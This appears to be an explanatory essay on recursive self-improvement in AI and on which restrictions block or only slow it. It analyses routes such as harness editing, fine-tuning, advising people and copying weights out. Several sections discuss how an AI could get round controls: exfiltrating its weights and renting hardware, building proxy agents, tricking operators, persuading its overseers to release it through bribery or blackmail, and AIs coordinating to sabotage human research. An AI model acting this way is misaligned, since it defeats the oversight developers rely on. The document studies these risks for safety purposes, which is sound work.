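# Which capability restrictions on AI systems also block recursive self-improvement

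## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and the gains make the next round of improvement more productive. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical question in the 2020s, when companies that build large AI models began using those models to do some of this work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* argues that a system able to build its own successor could do great good in science and health care, but could also make people more likely to lose control of AI. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that the company does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

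Developers can restrict what an AI system may do or use. Whether a restriction stops recursive self-improvement or only slows it down depends on how the process works.

### The parts of an AI system

Present-day AI systems are built around a model. The model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned and determine how it responds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how developers usually produce them. First, in pretraining, a program adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of human-made data well. Developers then fine-tune the model in several stages, training it further on new examples or rewards. Finally, they freeze the weights and deploy the model. A checkpoint is a version of the weights saved at any point.

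A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and tests around a model, together with the loop that runs it. A model on its own answers once and stops, but a harness makes it an agent that can run a program, read the error message and try again. The harness is ordinary text and code, so both people and the agent can read and edit it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, regard an agent editing its own harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

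The training pipeline produces the weights. It includes the data, code, settings, reward signals, jobs and approvals that turn a design into a trained model.

### The improvement loop

Improving any of these parts follows the same cycle. A person or system proposes a change, implements it, tests it, keeps it if it helps, and starts again from the result.

Anthropic tests each new model on a small-scale version of recursive self-improvement. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on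 how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a speedup of real training. The results are informative as a comparison between models and with the human researcher.

That exercise is unusually clear-cut because a timer and a set of checks determine which version is better. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which can be anything that signals the quality of a candidate change, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. Without an evaluator, the loop tends to repeat itself without making progress. In one experiment they describe, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent. Adding a single verification step at the third round restored progress.

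### One gain, a chain of gains, and recursion

People use "self-improvement" for three rather different things.

The first is a single improvement to AI made by an AI system. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. It found faster code for multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that AI models run on, and Google used its discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. However, the faster code did not guarantee a second discovery.

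In a chain of retained improvements, each round builds on the last. Consider a model that learns mathematics from its own work using a method called STaR. The model writes many solutions, a program keeps those that reach the correct answer, and developers fine-tune the model on them, then repeat the cycle with the stronger model. After enough rounds, the model could be much better at mathematics without improving at AI research skills such as choosing a training method or designing a test. Developers would still be using the same human-designed method in round ten as in round one. Chen and colleagues cite a diagnosis of this problem in industry, termed "scientific amnesia", in which a pipeline repeatedly retrains a model and the learned behaviours survive, but no knowledge builds up about how to run the next training campaign.

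AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is a borderline case of recursive self-improvement. Its search produced good games, which trained its network, and the better network then guided a better search. Genewein and colleagues count this as recursive improvement through data, with the program's design held fixed. The classification has some merit, since better play did produce better training data, but AlphaZero never became better at designing game-playing programs.

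Full recursion requires the gains to improve the process that produces them. Anthropic's November 2026 video for investors, from which the programmer Willison (2026) published transcribed extracts, describes a possible example: "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. With a 4x multiplier, 25 units of computing power do what 100 did before. Multipliers stack, so adding a 2x multiplier would let 100 units train a model that once needed 800. As long as human researchers find multipliers at a steady pace, the result is a chain of improvements. It becomes recursive if a model that owes its ability to one multiplier finds the next one sooner. Anthropic expects Claude to discover multipliers "entirely by itself", faster and faster, though it made this forecast to prospective investors.

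A little algebra helps here. Let $A$ stand for how good AI systems are at AI research, and suppose it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where $k$ is the basic speed of the research operation and $p$ measures how strongly present ability feeds into further gains. If $p$ is zero, progress is steady and nothing feeds back. Any positive $p$ gives recursion, but the kinds of growth differ enormously. Between 0 and 1, each year's gain is larger than the last while the percentage growth falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the percentage growth itself keeps rising and the equation reaches infinity on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues call that last case hyperbolic growth, and note that in finite systems friction typically bends the curve into an S-shape long before then.

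So recursion does not imply an explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without the equation. It adds that a model may improve at general tasks without improving at the particular research tasks that hold development back, and that more research output may not yield better systems.

### What the "self" is

In "recursive self-improvement", Genewein and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the process refers back to itself, so "auto-improvement" would do as well. It need not involve a program editing its own source code. In practice, the system that improves itself is usually a developer's whole research operation. In OpenAI's description of its own operation, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate the successful ideas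 into a core training run. Agents now do a growing part of this work, while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

Within an AI company, the research agent (the AI system that designs and runs experiments) can be a different system from the target system (the model and harness being improved). One model could spend months working on its successor's training code without changing its own weights. If the successor then takes over the research and does it better, the company as a whole has completed a loop of recursive self-improvement.

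Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work people may still do and on what must be able to change. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Sienicki and Sienicki allow humans to take part, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper by two Meta researchers, classifies self-improvement by what can change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the architecture or the code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" for the case in which all five can change, and calls that case theoretical.

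The looser definition is more useful for judging restrictions because improvement can compound while people are still involved, and a definition that requires full automation would exclude that case. Anthropic expects compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires research taste, the judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

### From Good to the 2026 survey

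The classic argument comes from a 1965 passage by the mathematician Irving John Good, quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a page of excerpts on organism.earth.

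I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion is too strong, because each machine might design a better one but take longer to do it if every design is harder than the last. His definition of such a machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also assumes that it surpasses them at AI research. Real systems are better at some tasks than others. Salvaggio argues that recent gains in mathematics and code came largely from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and that these gains do not necessarily bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires. Anthropic would reply that research taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

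Salvaggio credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the most exact account of a single program rewriting itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. The proof must take into account that a better rewrite might be found later. When the searcher finds such a rewrite and proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber derives from this that every rewrite the machine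 accepts is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

The Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some true statements have no proof in its formal system, as Kurt Gödel showed for any sound system that includes arithmetic, and others have proofs too long to find in time. This rules out most of what AI developers do. They learn whether a new mix of training data makes a language model better by training one and testing it, not by proving it beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that Chen and colleagues discuss, uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of modified versions of an agent's own code and checks them against coding benchmarks.

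By July 2026, Chen and colleagues had surveyed 1,250 papers on this kind of work, nearly three quarters of them posted that year. They sort the papers first by what the system improves.

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in use: outputs, harness, or weights that change during deployment | 393 |
| The model, through training on data or rewards it generates | 340 |
| The evaluator | 318 |
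| The research process itself | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety. The second question is how closed the loop is, meaning how much of it runs without human review. In the least closed kind, a person reviews each change. In the middle kind, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the middle kind and to what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system would also change the standard for what counts as better.

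A-Evolve-Training is the nearest published approach to a closed loop. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human in the loop, it ran the post-training (the training after pretraining) of a model with 30 billion parameters. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while the external score stayed flat, and it began penalizing candidates that showed this pattern. People had still set the objective and the space of options. The process improved the model being trained, but recursion would require that model to become better at running the next round.

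The survey covers only published research, and a single annotator classified it. The scarcity of closed loops in the survey is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the leading companies.

### Restrictions, and what they can do to a loop

A capability restriction is a limit on what an AI system can do or use. A developer sets one by withholding a resource or permission, or by keeping a skill out of the model. The main candidates are:

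- tools, code execution and network access: which programs an agent can run and what it can reach;
- model weights: whether an agent can read, copy or change them;
- the training pipeline: whether an agent can alter data, code or rewards, start training jobs or approve the results;
- AI research ability: whether the model has the skill to do machine-learning research and will use it;
- computing power: how many experiments an agent can run, and how large;
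- developers' own use of AI: how far a company lets its models work on their successors.

Self-improvement can take several routes, and some require much more than others. Rewriting a prompt, for example, takes far less than training a new model. A restriction can block a route by making it impossible, cap it by limiting how far it can go, or slow it by making each round take longer. In the equation, blocking a route removes only that route's contribution to growth, capping puts a ceiling on $A$, and slowing lowers $k$. Halving $k$ doubles the time needed to reach any given level of ability but doesn't prevent the system from reaching it.

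## The routes to self-improvement and what it takes to block them

An AI system can help produce a better one by at least six routes. It can rewrite a harness, fine-tune a model on data it has chosen, invent training methods or architectures, make training and inference (running a trained model) more efficient, advise the people who build its successor, or copy its weights to outside hardware and continue there. These routes need different resources, so a restriction that blocks one may not affect another.

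### What each route needs

Rewriting the harness requires the least, since the weights stay fixed. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) points out that this is the only route available for a closed model that outsiders reach through an API, the interface through which a company sells access. The result is a short document that people can read, undo or share. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method that takes few resources. Its harness sets the roles of several agents, their instructions, what they pass to one another and when they call the model. Each round compares the current harness with the previous one, and the history of those comparisons guides the next edit.

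The gains can be considerable. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues showing that spending extra computing power on revising and searching for answers can improve results more than spending it on a larger model. But *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an engineering framework for such systems, distinguishes bugs in how a model runs from limits of the model itself. A harness edit can fix a bug, but filling a gap in what the model has learned usually takes training. The model also loses the improvement whenever it runs without that harness.

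Fine-tuning improves a model by changing its weights. It needs data, a signal of which answers are good, hardware, and a way to update the model. In *SIA* (2026), an agent chooses between rewriting the harness and updating the weights of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The updates use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. An outside platform, Modal, generates the practice answers, assigns the rewards and adjusts the weights, so an agent can order training without handling a weights file.

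The harness and fine-tuning routes also reinforce each other. A better harness produces better records of work, which *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* proposes using as training data for later models, so a gain from editing a few instructions can end up in those models' weights.

Inventing a training method or an architecture takes more research ability and, eventually, enough computing power to train a strong model with it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tried the simplest version of this as an ordinary user, asking an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. The AI did so from one prompt with no real detail. When asked to improve the result, it tried and tested many changes, apparently with some success. The model was still poor, which Conitzer attributes to its small scale. The experiment shows that an AI can carry out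 the steps of training, which is easier than inventing a better method. Still, as Conitzer observes, researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea by trying many things, and a company's internal models have far more computing power to try them with.

Reducing the compute that training and inference need is partly ordinary programming, as in Anthropic's speed test. The agent doesn't have to change the weights, although someone has to put the faster code into use. Each compute multiplier found this way also leaves more computing power for the other routes.

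A model needs almost no access to advise people on experiments, because the people asking already have the weights, the pipeline and the chips. Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how much AI help of all kinds had sped up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose about as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. The estimate also covers agents that write and run code, so advice alone would presumably have achieved less.

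Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, though some people would not call the latter self-improvement. He was commenting on *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital about systems that are built from algorithms people understand and that do not extensively modify themselves. His view fits the looser definition of recursive self-improvement, under which people may take part. But approving the AI's designs does not necessarily keep people in control. Conitzer compares their position to that of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Judges already tend to defer to such programs, and overruling a superhuman AI's argument about its successor would be harder still.

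Copying the weights out requires read access to the files, a way to send them out of the developer's network, and outside machines that can run the model. The copy is free of the developer's restrictions but no more capable than the original, so it must then use one of the other routes to improve.

| Route | Running code | Weights and training pipeline | Computing power | AI research ability | Also essential |
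|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the harness | To test edits | None | Little | Some | Permission to edit the harness |
| Fine-tuning on chosen data | To prepare data and start jobs | A way to update weights, in-house or rented | Moderate | Some | A signal of which answers are good |
| Inventing methods or architectures | To run experiments | A pipeline to train the new model | Large for the final run | High | Permission for that run |
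| Making training and inference cheaper | To time and check code | Only to put the gain to use | Little to moderate | High | Someone to adopt the new code |
| Advising people | None by the model | People have both | People supply it | High | People who act on the advice |
| Copying weights out | To move the files | Read access to weights | Outside hardware | None to copy, some or high to improve | A way out of the network |

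Better hardware could count as a seventh route. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists it alongside learning, code and goals. An AI that designs chips for a company is in effect advising people. An AI acting alone might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

### The blocking test

A set of restrictions blocks self-improvement only if it removes something essential from every route. Let $R_i$ be the set of resources that route $i$ cannot do without, and let $X$ be the set that the restrictions remove. The block is complete only if

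$$X \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every route } i.$$

Mathematicians call such an $X$ a hitting set. If $X$ closes five routes but leaves a sixth open, it is not a hitting set, however securely it closes the five. The open route may be slow, in which case the restrictions still delay self-improvement.

The test is harder to pass than it looks because an agent may have a substitute for a blocked route. If it can train a model on either its developer's machines or a rented platform, blocking its access to the developer's machines still leaves it able to train on the platform.

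Suppose an agent inside an AI company can run code, read the model's weights and start training jobs. If the company withholds the weights, the agent can no longer copy them. It may well still be able to fine-tune the model, since it can submit jobs to a training service without seeing the resulting weights. It can also still edit its harness, speed up code and give advice.

Next the company takes away code execution. The agent can no longer run experiments, time a program or start a job itself. Instead, it writes out an experiment, an engineer runs it and pastes back the results, and the agent suggests what to try next. Each round takes longer, and the number of engineers limits how many ideas get tested. The agent can still draft a new prompt for itself, but it needs someone else to test whether the prompt is better.

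Even if the company also closes the training pipeline to the agent, the advice route remains. The model proposes a better training method, people implement it, and the successor gives better advice. That loop is recursive even though the model can't access its weights, run code or make decisions about training. To block it, the company must either deploy only models that can't do AI research or stop its staff from using models for that research.

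Research ability therefore deserves the closest attention. A model without it cannot invent training methods, find deep efficiency gains or give useful research advice. It is less clear whether rewriting a harness requires research ability, because an agent that corrects its own instructions after a failed test is mostly debugging, and it would be hard to remove that skill while keeping the model useful for programming. Fine-tuning can also work without research ability, as in STaR, where people designed the procedure and the model only supplies worked answers.

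Removing a model's research ability would not necessarily stop it from copying itself out of a company's systems. The model would have to get a large file past the company's security, which takes skill in hacking and in running computer systems but not in designing training runs. Once outside, it could rent more machines and run more copies of itself. To build a better successor, though, it would need research ability or help from outsiders who have it. So removing research ability limits this route only as long as no outsider supplies that ability.

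All six routes also need an evaluator, but withholding one is less practical. Anyone can time code to see whether it runs faster, public benchmarks are easy to obtain, and people who take an AI's advice will test the results themselves.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a system stays weak, either. Turchin argues that small optimizations at several levels, combined with learning, could add up to a mild form of superintelligence without recursion.

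### If the system looks for a way round

The test assumes that the list of routes is complete and that a closed route stays closed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument against relying on either assumption. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to improve themselves, along with other tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His reasoning does not depend on the goal. A chess program that makes its own search more efficient will play better in every later game, so few actions serve its goal better.

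Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, considers two ways to stop a system from modifying itself. One is an outer barrier, such as an operating system that keeps the program away from its own machine code. If self-modification serves its goals, a sufficiently intelligent system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. The other is an inner restraint, a kind of revulsion at changing its own code. A system with this restraint could still build proxy agents to do the computations it will not do itself, or add an interpreted layer (a second program running on top of the first) and change only that. By the same logic, it could trick an operator into making the change or hire outsiders to do it. Omohundro called trying to close off every option "a really hopeless task" and concluded that people should work on the goals of self-improving systems instead.

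Both workarounds closely resemble routes on the list. A harness is a changeable layer on top of fixed weights, and a newly trained successor can do what its predecessor is not allowed to do. A rule against an AI altering its own weights would permit either route.

Arbital generalises the point. In the example in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness and discover that it plans to administer heroin. They penalise heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise all drugs given by the AI, and it considers building a separate machine to give them, then paying people to do it. Each patch moves the AI to the most similar option that the patch missed. Arbital expects this under three conditions:

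- the AI searches for whatever achieves a result, so that blocking one option sends it to another with the same effect;
- the domain is too rich for people to list all the neighbouring options;
- the programmers cannot specify exactly what they value.

AI development plainly meets the second condition, unlike noughts and crosses, where anyone can check every square. Arbital's advice is to permit a list of known actions rather than forbid a list of bad ones. For a research agent, that would mean running only approved programs on approved data, which blocks routes nobody has thought of as well as familiar ones.

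Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* also proposes removing the AI's incentive to improve itself. If a barrier is the only defence and the AI has reason to defeat it, the developers have built a system that works against its own safety measures. The page presents removing the incentive as a research goal and gives no method for achieving it. Arbital's page on non-self-improving systems explains why good intentions would not be enough. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic, so they built calculators, and an AI that would prefer to think differently might do something similar.

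How much of this applies depends on the system. Omohundro's AI pursues a stable goal over its whole future. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find his arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and try to formalise them mathematically. Christiano, commenting on the heroin example, doubts that workable AI systems will maximise an explicitly defined goal at all. He thinks any design that maximises such a goal with added penalties is doomed for many other reasons.

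This objection is weaker against Arbital's version, which assumes only that the agent searches for ways to get a result, not that it has a lifelong drive. An agent told to speed up a training job may, if refused one tool, try another just to finish the task. That is enough to undermine a badly drawn restriction, but it gives the agent no reason to escape or to build a successor nobody asked for.

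Omohundro also assumes a system powerful enough to get past the barrier. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. A lower chance of success also weakens the motive for conflict, since cooperation becomes the better option. On this view, even a breakable barrier can work if it makes breaking out a worse prospect for the AI than working within the rules. Whether it does depends on the barrier's strength and on what the AI can expect from cooperating.

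Inner restraints may not have to be perfect either. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, not on every conceivable one. Outer restrictions therefore also make safety depend less on the AI's motivations, because they leave it fewer dangerous options. Even so, according to the essay, an AI with some long-term goals might still find the nearest unblocked strategy.

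### Why an AI might decline

The legal scholar Peter Salib starts from the same picture of goal-seeking machines but draws the opposite conclusion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an improved AI threatens its unimproved original in much the way that a superhuman AI threatens people. The argument requires only that an AI act as if it had fears and wants.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips considers building a more capable one. If it copies its own objective into the successor, and that objective counts only the clips each machine makes itself, it has created a stronger competitor for steel. Even if both machines share a single objective, they may learn to value different things. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because bending earned reward during its training, while the successor may discover that casting earns more and come to value casting.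 An AI that values bending would consider that successor a disaster, even though it does better on the objective in the code.

Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests, each of which took a key. In training, chests always outnumbered keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys. An AI could not easily protect such learned goals by writing them into a successor, because the goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody, including the AI, can yet interpret.

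An AI would not avoid the problem of aligning a successor by altering itself instead of building a separate machine. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals stable over time. Omohundro also saw the danger in self-modification and predicted that systems would deliberate carefully before attempting it. He expects such a system to work out its goals explicitly and carry them forward, whereas Salib expects it to get stuck, because aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for people.

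Whether the AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the result. Salib argues that recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can do it and few can advance machine learning, and that alignment is the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

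*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives the worry some mathematical support. Earlier proofs that an agent will keep its goals through self-modification assumed a perfect maximizer. In the paper's model, an agent that optimizes imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, while one that only lacks knowledge does not. Every real system optimizes imperfectly, so Salib's AI would be right to worry. But the same imperfection might prevent it from noticing the danger, in which case it would modify itself anyway.

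Salib's argument is also much stronger for some routes than for others. Retraining and new architectures could change what a system values, but a faster program for the same calculations should not. An AI can also test a harness edit and undo it. Exact copies start with the same goals, though Salib replies that a goal such as "maximize the metal that *I* bend" would make each copy a rival. An AI with the fears Salib describes could therefore still use several of the six routes.

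Salib's argument also assumes that the AI has goals of its own to protect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) isolates this assumption with a test question in which a model designing its successor must choose whether to align the successor with the official specification, at the cost of the model's own preferences, or secretly with the model's own values. A model that sincerely chose the specification would not have Salib's reason to refuse to design a successor.

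Most importantly, the AI may not have a say in whether it is improved. Salib grants that people could push past the plateau themselves, and might build tools with no awareness of their own goals and use them to improve AI. By late 2026, much of AI development fits this description. Salib observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk that one AI poses to another, yet far more capable models now speed up the development of their successors because developers ask them to. This doesn't refute Salib's claim about what an independent AI would choose, but it makes the claim much less reassuring.

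Even AIs that had a say might not hold back together. Salib thinks they could coordinate better than people, for instance by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research to prevent a dangerous successor. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim shares the hope that AI systems will succeed where people seem likely to fail. A commenter on the essay at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objects that an AI may reason, as companies do, that a competitor's AI will go ahead if it refuses. An AI would also be under pressure to believe that its alignment methods will work on the next model.

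A small game from Conitzer can be used to state the difficulty precisely. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to whoever does it and causes expected damage $r$ to both. If $r = 3/2$ and a second start adds no further damage, both get 0 when neither starts. When only one starts, it gets $-1/2$ and the other gets $-3/2$. When both start, each gets $-1/2$. Holding back is the best reply to a party that holds back, and starting is the best reply to one that starts, so it is stable for both to hold back and also for both to start. If each start adds its own damage, holding back is better whatever the other party does. Conitzer had companies and countries in mind, but the payoffs apply equally well to Salib's AIs. Whether they held back would depend on whether each new successor brings a separate danger or the first one already brings all of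 it.

A developer therefore cannot count on an AI's self-interest to block a route to self-improvement. That restraint would end with the first system that solved alignment to its own goals, or wrongly believed it had.

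## Limits on tools, code execution and network access

A model can act only through the tools its harness provides, and a developer can withhold any of them. The more access a system has, the more of the self-improvement loop it can carry out without human help.

### Four levels of access

With text-only access, a system receives a prompt and returns an answer. It can propose a change to a training method and write the code, but a person has to run the code and report what happened.

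Read-only tools let the system search research papers, a company's code and records of past experiments. It can then make better-informed proposals without people having to tell it what others have already tried. It still cannot use these tools to get a result that nobody has produced yet.

A system that can run code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) can carry out the whole self-improvement loop. How far it gets depends on what the developer puts in the sandbox. An ordinary sandbox is enough to test a harness edit or train a very poor language model, as Conitzer's AI did. One with good training data, model weights and a cluster of AI chips is enough for serious research.

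Open network access adds everything outside the sandbox. The system can download data, query other companies' models and rent hardware.

| Access | Propose a change | Implement it | Test it | Keep it and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | From training and the prompt | Writes code for people to install | No | No |
| Tools that read | Also from papers and past results | Writes code for people to install | No | No |
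| Code execution in isolation | Also from its own results | Yes | With the data and chips inside | Inside the sandbox |
| Open network | Also from the live internet | Yes | Also on rented hardware | Also outside the sandbox |

### Why running code matters most

The biggest step is from reading to running code, because people and AI systems are both bad at predicting which machine-learning ideas will work before someone tests them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea, written by either another expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterward. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' scores barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The difference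 between the final scores was not statistically significant.

Those AI ideas date from 2024. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol proposed changes to the design or training of language models, and the researchers checked each proposal by training a model from scratch. For autoregressive models, the usual kind that write text one piece at a time, 52.5 percent of the proposals made the model worse.

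In the same experiment, reading the results of 300 earlier experiments reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of harmful proposals to 29.6 percent but barely changed the average improvement. Past results helped more with diffusion models, which produce text by gradually refining a rough version. For these models, the harmful share fell from 38.9 percent to zero and the average gain more than doubled.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, measured what a model gains from seeing the results of its own ideas. In their system, a model proposes 50 or 80 ideas at a time, writes the code for each and runs the experiments on a cluster of AI chips. The scores go into the prompt for the next batch. On one task, fine-tuning a small model for mathematics, the system raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent within ten rounds, slightly above the 68.8 percent achieved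 by the best student in a Stanford graduate class. On the other, training a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, it cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

To check whether better results came simply from trying many ideas and keeping the best one, Si and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same number of attempts in two conditions. The system ran every idea in both, but GPT-5 saw the results of its earlier ideas in only one. It did much better in that condition from the second batch onwards.

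People could run the experiments and paste the results back, but this kind of search needs many experiments. Each model in the training-speed task proposed 800 ideas. If an engineer needed one hour to implement and start each one, the search would take 20 working weeks. The experts in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* spent 100 hours on a full research project, and at that rate the search would take about 40 years.

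### Anthropic's code output

Anthropic's history provides a rough natural experiment, because its engineers worked with Claude both before and after it could run code. When Claude was only a chatbot, they asked it for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, as a research preview in February 2025.

Anthropic tracks how many lines of code each engineer merges into its shared codebase per day. The number was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few percent before Claude Code to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

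The flat stretch is informative because it includes the years when engineers already had a chatbot that wrote code. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, helps explain why that made so little difference. If a fraction $f$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If typing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's time and a chatbot cuts that to zero, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times faster, because the engineer still has to run, test and debug the code. An agent that can run code also takes over much of the testing and debugging. At Anthropic, human code review has since become the bottleneck.

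The main problem with this natural experiment is that the models improved at the same time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Opus 3 would probably have achieved little with permission to run code, and Sonnet 3.7 might have raised output somewhat even without it. Developers tend to grant a permission once a model can use it, so the effect of the permission is hard to separate from the effect of the better model.

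Claude could already run code in 2025, so the second turning point, the faster climb in 2026, came mostly from better models doing more with the same access. Removing that access now would presumably set Anthropic back much more than it would have in early 2025.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress because they measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff surveyed in March 2026 estimated their own gain at about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. Some of the new code goes into cleanup and exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have built, which may do little to improve the next model.

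Anthropic's record is therefore consistent with running code mattering a great deal, but it cannot show how much. The GPT-5 comparison is better evidence of cause because it kept the same model and changed only the feedback. However, it covers only one small training task, while Anthropic's record covers a whole company.

### An AI that only answers questions

Limiting an AI to text-only access is also an old safety proposal. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on controlling such an AI, calls it an Oracle AI and defines it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The hope is that even a very powerful system can do little harm if people decide what to do with each answer.

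The obvious weakness of these limits is that an AI's answers still have effects. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers a perfectly boxed oracle (an AI that only answers questions) that aims to escape. The paper assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead to its release, perhaps through bribery, blackmail or feigned kindness. In informal role-playing experiments, people acting as the oracle talked their supervisors into releasing them surprisingly often.

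The advice route to self-improvement, in which people use a model's suggestions to build its successor, works even if the model is an oracle that has no goals and only gives honest answers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) describes this kind of recursion. Developers fold each advance in algorithms or training into the tools they use to make the next one, so AI technology as a whole improves without any agent striving to improve itself. Drexler gave the example of automatic translation, which could become superhuman without becoming an agent because it only turns one string of text into another. A system that turns a description of a training run into a better training recipe would be similar.

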